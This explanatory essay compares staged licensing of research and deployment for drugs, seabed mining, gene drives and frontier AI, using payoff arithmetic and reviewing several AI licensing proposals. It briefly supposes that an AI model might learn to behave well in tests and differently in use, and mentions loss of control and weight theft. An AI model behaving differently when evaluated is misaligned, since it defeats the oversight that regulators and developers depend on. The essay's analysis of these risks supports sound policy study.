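# Separating permission to research from permission to deploy in staged licensing

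## What staged licensing is and where four regimes draw the line

Under staged licensing, a developer needs one permission to study or build something and a later permission, based on different evidence, to use it at scale. Drug regulators work this way, and the bodies that oversee deep-seabed mining and the release of genetically modified organisms do so to varying degrees. Researchers and legislators have proposed the same for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The regulator lets the work start because it expects to know more by the time it has to decide about use. The question is whether it can allow the research and still keep the decision on use open until the impact assessment is complete.

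### The terms

A research permission lets its holder explore, test, train or try something out, but not use it at scale. In the United States, every drug under study must have Investigational New Drug status, which allows a company to give an unproven compound to trial patients but not to sell it. A company needs a deployment permission to mine, market, release or put something into general use. For the same drug, this is the marketing authorisation.

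A gate is a point that a project may not pass until a regulator allows it, such as between the last clinical trial and the first sale. Reporting duties are not gates. For example, a 2023 US executive order on AI required developers of certain models to send test results to the government, but once they had done so, they could continue without approval.

An impact assessment is a study of likely harms and benefits that must be completed before the decision it informs. US law requires one, called an environmental impact statement, before a company may mine the deep seabed. The law also requires one for exploration, according to *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a final rule from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency that licenses American seabed miners.

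Approval regulation bars anyone from selling or using a product until a regulator approves it on the evidence of required tests. For example, an aircraft manufacturer load-tests and flies prototypes, and it may sell the design only after the Federal Aviation Administration has verified the results. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asks whether the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit AI, and it treats both the required tests and the regulator's veto as essential to the definition. Many other rules keep products off a market without requiring experiments, or require experiments without giving anyone a veto. The two powers reinforce each other. The regulator can dictate how a firm tests because the firm needs the results to win approval, and since the regulator probably sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would, the firm tests more than it otherwise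 would.

The American version grew out of a poisoning in 1937. According to Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a drug company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress passed an act requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it added a requirement for clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

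The last term, containment, means the physical, biological or technical limits meant to keep the effects of research inside the research site. Examples include a cage that holds modified mosquitoes and a computer without an internet connection. The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a report by a US scientific committee, uses "containment" only for physical barriers, such as greenhouses and uninhabited islands. It uses "confinement" for ecological and biological limits, such as an organism's dependence on a nutrient missing from its surroundings. The committee found that other writers use the two words interchangeably, and the broad sense is more convenient for comparing insects with software.

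### Four regimes

**Seabed minerals.** A polymetallic nodule is a lump of mineral, on or just below the surface of the deep seabed, that contains manganese, nickel, cobalt or copper. The first gate is exploration, which covers searching for deposits and testing equipment; the second is exploitation, or commercial mining. For countries that have joined the Law of the Sea Convention, the International Seabed Authority (ISA) decides. Under its *Draft Exploitation Regulations* (2019), an expert commission would recommend a mining plan and the ISA's Council would approve it. The United States has not joined, and NOAA decides for American companies. An estimate of the deposit, the results of equipment tests and environmental data from the site should pass from the first gate to the second. The ISA has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea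 Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. It had still not adopted its rules for mining in October 2026, when Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, noted that the United States had already begun to license commercial recovery on its own.

A drug company needs permission to run clinical trials and then authorisation to market the drug. In the United States, the FDA makes both decisions. Testing follows a fixed order, starting with animal studies. Phase I trials then look for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and efficacy in people who have it. The regulator sees the results at roughly the same time as the firm. The firm then compiles the trial and manufacturing data into a dossier, and a review team takes six to ten months to decide on it.

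**Gene drives.** A parent normally passes a given version of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change that is passed to more than half, so a self-sustaining drive can spread through a wild population from a small release. The National Academies, adapting World Health Organization guidance on modified mosquitoes, set out a path from laboratory work to restricted field tests, then to staged release into the open environment and surveillance afterwards. Permission for laboratory and field tests is the first gate, and permission for open release is the second. No single body controls both gates. Biosafety committees and funders are involved early, and public authorities and local communities have a say once organisms leave the laboratory. Researchers carry forward data on how stable the drive is across generations, how well the modified organisms survive and breed,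 and how the drive affects other species. They compare these data with thresholds they set before the work began.

**Frontier AI.** The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes a training run as the computation that uses enormous amounts of data to turn a mass of random numbers into a program that can write software or pass a bar exam. The first gate would come before training or testing and the second before release, with test results passed from one to the other. Few binding gates exist so far, and developers mostly decide for themselves. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, invites companies to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and disclaims any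 authority for a mandatory licence. Six companies have also agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Three stronger bills are before Congress, but none is law yet. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

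### What the sequence takes for granted

Staged licensing makes sense only if the research itself does little harm. Legislators have not always assumed that it does, as the American requirement for an impact statement before exploration shows. In drug trials, the direct harm falls on a limited number of participants. A gene-drive field test is more worrying because even a confined trial involves a deliberate, if limited, release into the environment. If the organisms escape and persist, they may in effect be deployed before regulators have decided whether to allow it. With AI, some of the danger arises before any release. Smith's example is a foreign state stealing a powerful model from a badly secured computing centre while the model is still in training. *Certified Safe* adds that a thief who obtains the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, is in much the same position as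 if he had trained the model himself, without the expense. It also lists among the main difficulties of approval regulation that a developer might use an unapproved model inside the company.

The research must also yield the evidence that the second decision needs. NOAA gave this as its original reason for licensing in sequence, since mining technology was immature in the 1980s and a company could hardly complete an application for commercial recovery without exploring first. Medicines meet this condition best. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulators usually know what might go wrong, especially liver damage, and have established ways of measuring it, and that trials are large enough to analyze many adverse events statistically. They doubt that frontier AI is like this, because the regulated product is hard to define when many parties build and use it, and nobody can yet reliably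 estimate the probability of some of the harms. Their doubts date from 2024 and testing methods can improve, but better tests will not make the product easier to define.

These two conditions conflict because the more closely a test resembles real use, the more the regulator learns and the less safely one can call it research. Tests on a caged population can show whether a gene drive passes from parent to offspring as designed, but the National Academies largely leave it to field trials and staged release to show how the drive fares under changing weather and varying densities of wild animals. The conflict is less severe in medicine because a trial can give the actual drug to patients and still stop at a few thousand people. It may not be possible to limit a self-sustaining gene drive in this way.

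Finally, the regulator must remain free to refuse. That requires legal power and the ability to notice when someone has bypassed the gate. Insurers help drug regulators with this because they pay for treatment from recognised providers and for products on their lists, so a company would struggle to sell a secret medicine for long. Freedom to refuse also requires some independence from the applicant. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments and hardly any from the decision, so an applicant reaches the second gate having already spent most of the money. Drug regulators have a counterweight, since a firm with more drugs in development has good reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge them. American seabed rules instead strengthen the applicant's position, because the exploration licence gives its holder a priority of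 right over rivals at the second gate.

The AI case shows that a government can stop a product without having a formal second gate. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) describes how, after the developer Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the US government imposed export controls so hard to comply with that the company shut the models down for weeks. Another developer, OpenAI, delayed a release at the government's reported request. Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute and opposes pre-approval of AI in general, calls the result a licensing system in disguise, and a worse one than the FDA's because it has no published standard and no appeal. Even for readers who disagree with him about licensing, the 
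case shows that without a formal gate, no one knows in advance what evidence would satisfy the government.

### Three views

People who accept all three conditions will license research and deployment separately. In their view, permitting research provides information at little risk, and that information is valuable because they can still decide whether to permit deployment.

A second view is that the regulator should license the research itself, because research may cause harm or because the regulator may not be free to refuse deployment later. If a training run can produce a model worth stealing, or an organism in a field trial can spread, a licence required only at deployment comes too late. And if refusal becomes impractical once the developer has spent its money, the regulator should treat the decision to allow research as the one that matters. *Certified Safe* proposes such a scheme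 for AI. A company planning to train a model above a large threshold of computation would need authorisation before it began, based on its security measures and estimates of what the model would be able to do. It would also need a separate certificate before deployment, so a research licence need not replace the later one.

The third view is that the two stages should merge. NOAA's 2026 rule lets a company apply for exploration and commercial recovery together, on the ground that decades of mapping and equipment trials by others have already supplied much of what each applicant once had to find out alone. Companies can still apply for the two in sequence. A combined application still requires an environmental impact statement, but the applicant's estimate of the deposit and its monitoring plan may be preliminary. Smith sketches a looser form of merged licence for AI, in which a developer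 gets one permission before development starts and must keep meeting its conditions through training and deployment to retain it. The regulator would then make no separate decision about deployment and would decide only whether to withdraw the existing permission.

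## The case for allowing research and deciding on deployment later

Before anyone has studied a new drug or AI model, a regulator cannot know whether its use would do more good than harm. If the regulator bans the research, the public loses every product that would have turned out well, and nobody finds out which ones those were. Approving use without research means that people learn a product's effects only by using it. The case for separate permissions is that allowing research avoids both mistakes, provided the regulator can still refuse deployment afterwards.

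### The calculation

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad. Deploying it is worth 100 if it is good and does 200 worth of irreversible harm if it is bad. Research costs 10 and reveals which it is.

| Choice | If good | If bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | +100 | −200 | −50 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research, then decide | +90 | −10 | +40 |

Allowing research is the better choice because the regulator approves the technology for deployment if it turns out to be good and loses only the money spent on research if it turns out to be bad.

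People who disagree about the technology can still agree to allow research and decide on deployment later. A sceptic who puts the chance of a good outcome at 20% expects immediate deployment to lose 140, while an enthusiast who puts it at 80% expects a gain of 40. Both expect to do better with research, which is worth 10 to the sceptic and 70 to the enthusiast. With these payoffs, research beats the alternatives for anyone whose estimate is between 10% and 95%.

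This assumes that a bad technology never gets out once the regulator knows it is bad. Let e be the probability that it does, perhaps because someone steals it, a test organism escapes or the regulator gives in to pressure. The average loss is 0.5 × 200 × e, so the value of research falls to 40 − 100e. Separate permissions beat an outright refusal only if e is below 40%. If the harm is 2,000 instead of 200, the value is 40 − 1,000e, and e must be below 4%. A second gate that is good enough for an ordinary product may therefore be far too weak for one that could cause a catastrophe.

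The threshold is even lower for the sceptic, who puts the chance of a good outcome at 20% and the harm at 200. For her, research is worth 10 − 160e, so it is worthwhile only if e is below about 6%. Someone can therefore agree that research would be informative and still reasonably oppose it, because she doubts that the regulator will be able to refuse deployment afterwards.

### What the example leaves out

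Real tests make mistakes. If a test passes 10% of bad technologies and fails 10% of good ones, research is worth only 25, even if the regulator can enforce every refusal. Research is then worthwhile only if the chance that a bad technology escapes after failing the test is below about 28%. If the test cannot tell good from bad at all, the regulator spends 10 and learns nothing.

Delay also lowers the value of research. If a good technology loses a fifth of its value during the research, research is worth 30 and the limit on e falls to 30%.

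All harm in the example is also permanent. If the regulator could recall a bad technology after it had done a harm of only 20, deploying immediately would be worth 40, the same as research, and the public would get the technology sooner. The case for testing first is therefore strongest for technologies that nobody can recall, but a leak of those technologies would also do the most harm.

Finally, the example treats e as fixed and a refusal as worth zero. Research may raise e, because by the end there is a finished product to steal and investors have counted on approval. A refusal may also be worth less than zero if a competitor abroad deploys the same technology anyway.

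### Who should run the tests and who should judge them

In the example, one decision-maker pays for the research and acts on the result. In practice, a firm usually pays for the tests and a regulator judges them, and the two want different things. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models mathematically how this difference affects both the testing and the decision.

Henry and Ottaviani begin with a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the 1940s, in which one person buys evidence bit by bit and decides when to stop. The best policy is to approve the product if the probability that it is good reaches an upper threshold, give up if it falls to a lower one, and keep testing in between. Henry and Ottaviani then divide the job between a firm and an evaluator. The firm pays for the tests and earns the same amount from approval whether the product is good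 or bad. The evaluator, who may be a regulator or the patients themselves, gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, but pays nothing for the tests. Both see all the results.

How much the evaluator gains from research depends partly on whether it can demand more evidence. Suppose the firm may ask for approval only once, and the evaluator must answer yes or no on the evidence presented. The evaluator will approve if it doesn't expect a loss, which in the example means the product is at least two-thirds likely to be good. The firm knows this and stops testing when it reaches that point. If tests and delay cost nothing, the firm could get 75 of every 100 products approved, and 25 of those would be bad. The harm from the 25 bad products would cancel the benefit from the 50 good ones, so the evaluator would gain nothing from the research. Henry and Ottaviani compare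 this arrangement to drug review in the early twentieth century, when a council of the American Medical Association judged drugs on the evidence companies supplied and could not ask for more.

The 1938 drug act let the FDA ask firms for more evidence. An evaluator with this power holds out for stronger evidence and approves fewer bad products. But the firm then faces longer and costlier testing, so it gives up sooner when early results are poor, and abandons some good products. The evaluator can do better by announcing its standard before the research starts and sticking to it, as the FDA has been able to do since 1962. The best standard to announce is lower than the one it would otherwise hold out for, because the firm will then persist longer with doubtful products, which leaves both the firm and the evaluator better off.

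Keeping the decision on deployment open should mean that the regulator waits for the evidence before deciding, but says in advance what evidence would be enough for approval. Sticking to that standard is difficult because, once the firm has met it, the regulator would like more tests at the firm's expense.

Henry and Ottaviani also ask which arrangement is best for the firm and the evaluator together. When tests are free and delay does no harm, it is best for the evaluator to announce its standard, because it then gets complete information and makes no mistakes. When tests are expensive enough or delay does enough harm, it is better to let the firm ask once and force an answer. An evaluator that sets the standard pays for none of the testing and receives none of the firm's profit, so it demands more evidence than is worth collecting. The evaluator can refuse approval in every version of the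 model, so this result does not support selling products without approval, although opponents of approval regulation could cite it.

In the model, a regulator should also stop some research before it starts. When a product looks unpromising from the outset, a regulator that counts the firm's costs as well as the public's gains should set a standard so high that the firm never begins. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the FDA's power to put a proposed drug trial on hold. The FDA sometimes uses this power to stop trials. Of the 1,410 applications to begin trials that it received in 2013, it put 8.9% on hold and eventually authorised about half of those.

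However, the model has no equivalent of e. It assumes that rejected products do no harm and that research costs money but cannot injure anyone. The results are therefore useful for designing a second gate that holds, but not for judging whether it will hold.

### The deployment licence for AI

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, applied the drug model to AI. Under their deployment licence, a developer would need permission before releasing a new frontier model widely and would lose that permission if it stopped meeting safety standards. They suggested that the standards should require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, check whether people could control the model and let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether the developer could release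 the model and with what restrictions, if any. If important new information emerged later, the developer would repeat the assessment.

They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI and might overburden developers if governments applied it to the models of 2023. They also doubted that a deployment licence would be enough, because theft, leaks and internal use can all cause harm before release. Each adds to e. They suggested a development licence as a possible complement.

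American legislators have mostly chosen weaker rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

That month Anthropic called for stronger powers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, explains why the company had previously concentrated on transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might well have missed the worst of them. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Disclosure rules let legislators learn first and regulate later, which applies the reasoning behind staged licensing to lawmaking.

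Amodei believes binding rules are now needed because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier AI poses real risks to cybersecurity. He wants developers to put frontier models through technical tests and audits, as manufacturers do with aircraft, and the government to have releases "blocked or reversed" if the models fall short. He adds that stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. This fits the arithmetic above, since the larger the possible harm, the less leakage is acceptable under separate permissions.

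The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator to review their risk assessments.

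On enforcement, the framework gives legislators a set of options. A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with safeguards.

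The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court for these remedies rather than act on its own assessment of the risk.

This is weaker than a deployment licence because the framework does not make a developer wait for the agency's decision before releasing a model. The government might therefore not act until a dangerous model is already in use. If legislators also forbid the agency to rely on its own judgement, the finding that a model is too dangerous must come from the developer or an evaluator it hired. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop around for lenient evaluators and suggests that regulators could assign highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.

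The power to reverse a release gives more protection when the model runs only on the company's own servers. The company can then withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the export-control order took effect at once, and the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. No order could have the same effect on a model whose weights outsiders had already copied.

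*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) said the June proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. By September, Senate negotiators also wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

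In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that set a demanding test for halting a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge could do so only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. This reverses the burden of proof used in drug approval. In the example, a regulator should refuse a technology that is as likely to be bad as good. Under the draft bill, such a technology might well be released, because the government would have to show that the threat was imminent.

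### Does the drug model fit AI?

Unlike a tablet, an AI model may change after approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training can change a model's behavior and capabilities, and that the software it is embedded in can change the risk. It is hard to say when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but incidents involving differently modified models are harder to combine, which weakens the evidence. A company that deploys a model it did not build may also lack the expertise and access to test it properly.

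One answer is to accept a rough definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats legal thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure, which so far has mainly been the computing power used in training. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) ties approval to the acts of training a model, releasing its weights and opening access to it through an online interface, and argues that agencies could adapt the rules as the technology changes. These approaches settle who needs permission and when, but not whether an approval still holds after a customer has altered the model. Anthropic's framework goes a little further by requiring a new safety document when a developer deploys a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards, but it does not cover changes made by others.

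Regulators may also see too little of the testing. Henry and Ottaviani assume that the evaluator sees every result, and drug regulators come fairly close to doing so. Carpenter and Ezell found that AI developers were reluctant to share information about their models and did not always document their own tests. They contrast this with banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Legislation could narrow this gap. Anthropic's framework, for instance, would give evaluators unredacted reports and access to the developer's most capable models.

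Another objection is that an AI model could harm people who have never used it, in countries whose regulators had no say, whereas a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. Strict rules in one country might also push laboratories and data centres into countries with laxer rules. Refusing permission would then protect the public only if other governments refused too.

Carpenter and Ezell partly answer this objection themselves. Europe long had looser drug rules than the United States, but it later moved towards the stricter American standard. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because a country with lax drug rules mainly endangered its own patients while it caught up, whereas lax AI rules could endanger people in other countries. Training a frontier model also takes so much computing power that data centre owners might notice an unreported attempt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,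 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes adding international institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The deepest objection is that the probabilities needed for the calculation may be unknown. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot say how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that AI presents a worse problem, because there may be possible harms that nobody has thought of. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also learn in training to behave well in tests and differently in use.

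Supporters of staged licensing can reply that ignorance is the reason for doing research. They are right, but research is worthwhile only if the tests can distinguish good products from bad ones. Carpenter and Ezell themselves answer that regulators can learn. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The 1906 drug act let the government remove medicines from sale but not block them beforehand, and later requirements drew on advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration and reporting and add stronger powers as tests improve. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach has a serious weakness, because the worst harms could occur before regulators have learned enough to prevent them, and could be hard to recover from.

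## The case for requiring permission before the research

Some researchers and campaigners want the decisive approval to come before the research. They argue that some research is dangerous in itself, that some results cannot be taken back or kept secret, and that a finished product creates pressure to use it.

### The argument

In the earlier example, research was worth 40 − 100e, where e is the probability that a bad technology gets out even though the regulator knows it is bad. If the research itself can also cause an accident, with probability r and harm H, its value falls to 40 − 100e − rH. A 1% chance of an accident with a harm of 4,000 cancels the entire benefit, even if the second gate never fails. Regulators can lower e by making the second gate stricter, but that doesn't lower r, because the accident happens before the developer reaches that gate.

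The theft of an AI model during training is one such accident. Smith suggests that a deployment licence could impose conditions on how the developer trained the model, which would give developers a reason to guard it. But by the time the regulator refuses a licence because security was poor, a thief may already have the model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns of a worse accident, in which companies build AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task before anyone knows how to control it. This could lead to human extinction. Since nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, the paper proposes stopping training well short of that point. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how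 people run it as well as how they train it, which would require more invasive monitoring.

The second premise is that a company cannot recall a discovery once others have read it, as it could recall a drug. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding papers on nuclear physics in 1940. One of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, and relied instead on heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

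In AI, the comparable discoveries are better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut that computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress in a single step. If a careful developer publishes such a method, careless developers can use it too.

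The third premise is about pressure on the regulator. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions adapt to a technology, until those with an interest in keeping it can obstruct control. This is the weakest reason for requiring permission before research, because legislators could protect the deployment decision in other ways, such as setting the standard of evidence in advance, but have no comparable remedy for a stolen model or a published method.

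The premises also call for different gates. If the danger lies in a particular experiment, the regulator can set conditions for that experiment and leave other research alone. If it lies in the knowledge, the regulator has to control even small experiments that could not hurt anyone directly. If the worry is pressure, the regulator should decide before the developer has spent much money.

### The Collingridge dilemma

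The dilemma that Amodei cited comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology. Early on, people can control a technology but do not yet know enough about its social effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

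Advocates of early control rely on the second half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is hard to control once it is entrenched. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, for instance, argued that managing a technology "upstream" is better than regulating it after that point, according to Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). The first half, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, counts against them, because a regulator who decides before the research must do so without its results. The dilemma supports requiring permission before research only if some mistakes are too large to correct afterwards.

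Collingridge's own remedies were different, and Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect them. He wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning that people could discover mistakes and correct them. He recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that still perform well when people make errors. He also thought that many small units were more flexible than a few large, specialised and expensive ones.

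A regulator can determine early whether anyone could reverse the next step. A drug trial is mostly reversible because doctors can stop giving the drug, although they may be unable to undo an injury to a participant. No one could reverse the release of a self-sustaining gene drive or of model weights that anyone can copy.

### Three proposals for AI

*Certified Safe* keeps both permissions. Salvador bases the scheme mainly on the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and it has six main steps:

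1. **Report.** The developer tells the regulator how much computation it plans to use. Only models that need more than 10^26 operations go further, although the regulator may include a smaller one with an unusual design.
2. **Training authorisation.** The developer submits the model's design, its training data, a timetable, safety measures and evidence that the data centre is secure against theft. It also predicts how capable the model will be at set points during training, with margins of error. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this before training can begin.
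3. **Monitored training.** The developer tests the model at each of those points. If the results fall outside the predicted range, it must revise its later predictions, and the board can demand tighter security or stop the run.
4. **Agreed requirements.** While training continues, the regulator and the developer draw up a list of everything the model must satisfy before deployment, and plan experiments for each item.
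5. **Tests.** The developer runs the experiments. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests and can add its own.
6. **Deployment card.** This document states how and where the developer may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal, and inspections and further tests continue afterwards.

Developers have a reason to make the predictions in the second step accurate, because predicting too much means paying for unnecessary precautions and predicting too little risks a halt. The predictions are also a weak point, because some abilities appear suddenly during training. The regulator cannot settle everything at the first gate, so it approves a forecast and keeps checking it.

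Salvador considers five of the scheme's difficulties serious. Regulators may not be able to write a complete list of requirements, and developers may not be able to prove that a model meets them. Companies could secretly use unapproved models, the computation threshold will become outdated, and the process could slow American developers relative to foreign rivals. He worries less about unauthorised training runs, which are hard to hide. He also accepts that a government might start by requiring approval only for deployment, then require it for training once models become more likely targets for theft.

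*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train. Data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application added no significant capabilities.

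The compute licence makes the training licence harder to evade. A data centre just below the limit would need more than three years at full speed to complete a run of 10^25 operations, although a developer might split the work among several data centres.

ControlAI would also ban some capabilities at any scale, including AI that exceeds human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI. In a version of the proposal meant for any country, the regulator could also punish violations by withdrawing licences, deleting the AI system and pursuing criminal charges. The ban on AI that improves other AI would disrupt existing work, because frontier companies are already trying to automate the jobs of their own engineers and researchers, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

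The MIRI agreement would stop much of the research itself. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models above 10^23. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and companies could keep offering existing models.

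The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, decentralised training and more powerful AI chips. A technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades, so the proposal is closer to a moratorium with some exemptions than to staged licensing.

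The three proposals would treat the same work very differently:

| Activity | *Certified Safe* | ControlAI | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a better general training method on eight chips | No permission needed | No permission needed, but a ban if an AI does the work | Monitoring or a ban |
| Training run of 10^23 operations | No permission needed | No permission needed | Inspectors' approval |
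| Training run of 5 × 10^24 | No permission needed | No permission needed | Ban |
| Training run of 5 × 10^25 | No permission needed | Training licence | Ban |
| Training run of 2 × 10^26 | Training authorisation | Training licence | Ban |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, is below the first two thresholds but above the MIRI one. Only the MIRI agreement fully reflects the premise that knowledge can be dangerous. Under the other two, researchers are mostly free to invent better methods, and restrictions begin when someone uses a great deal of computation.

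### Moratoria on gene drives and seabed mining

Proposals to restrict gene drives also differ in how much they would stop. In 2016, more than 160 civil society groups asked the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity for a moratorium on applied research and development as well as release. In January 2020, the European Parliament called for a narrower moratorium on releasing gene-drive organisms into nature, including in field trials, which would still allow laboratory work. The National Academies' committee supported both laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials, but thought the evidence was insufficient to justify release.

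Most calls for a pause in the deep sea cover mining but not exploration. Germany called for a pause on mining in 2022, while a German federal agency held two exploration contracts. Hundreds of marine scientists have asked governments not to allow mining until there is enough evidence about the damage. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, voted in 2021 for a moratorium on both mining and new exploration contracts.

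The reasons for restricting research differ by field. Sampling the seabed does far less damage than mining it, so the case against new exploration contracts depends more on the fear that exploration will lead to mining. Opponents of gene-drive field trials can object to the trial itself, because the organisms might spread. Supporters of a pause on research also need to explain what would end it, because the pause makes it harder to obtain the evidence that could end a pause on use.

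### Freedom of inquiry and the First Amendment

Scientists often cannot predict what their research will find or how it will be used. A regulator that licenses research must judge it anyway, and may reject unfamiliar ideas because nobody can yet show that they are safe. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that the danger justifies an exception and that the restrictions can be narrow enough to exempt AI for specific uses, such as diagnosing disease.

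The objection also has legal force in the United States. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government actions that stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher examine how these protections would apply to licensing AI models and to classifying AI research as secret.

In one precedent, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court treated the program as speech. The appeals court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but not model weights. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

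Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme could be constitutional even if the First Amendment protects models. It may need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government may have to justify any refusal. That last condition is hard to reconcile with approval regulation, which requires the developer to show that its product is safe. The condition would not apply if a court decided that the scheme regulated what a model does, regardless of any message it conveys.

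Classifying research would be much harder to defend. Courts would presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In effect, they would require the evidence that Collingridge expected to arrive too late. The government won such a case in 1979, when a district court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The judge in that case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas a government restricting AI research would have to rely largely on predictions.

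A law requiring permission for large training runs is therefore easier to defend in court than one that restricts ideas. The MIRI agreement is especially open to legal challenge because it would restrict teaching and publication, and a treaty cannot override the First Amendment.

### Small experiments and outdated thresholds

A threshold based on computation misses dangerous models that need less of it. In 2024 Salvador cited a forecast that the cost of training a model as capable as one at the 10^26 threshold would fall from more than $150 million to $1 million by 2028, and to less than $100,000 before 2030. If the regulator lowered the threshold to keep up, it would eventually have to supervise anyone with a few chips. Otherwise, dangerous models would go unreviewed.

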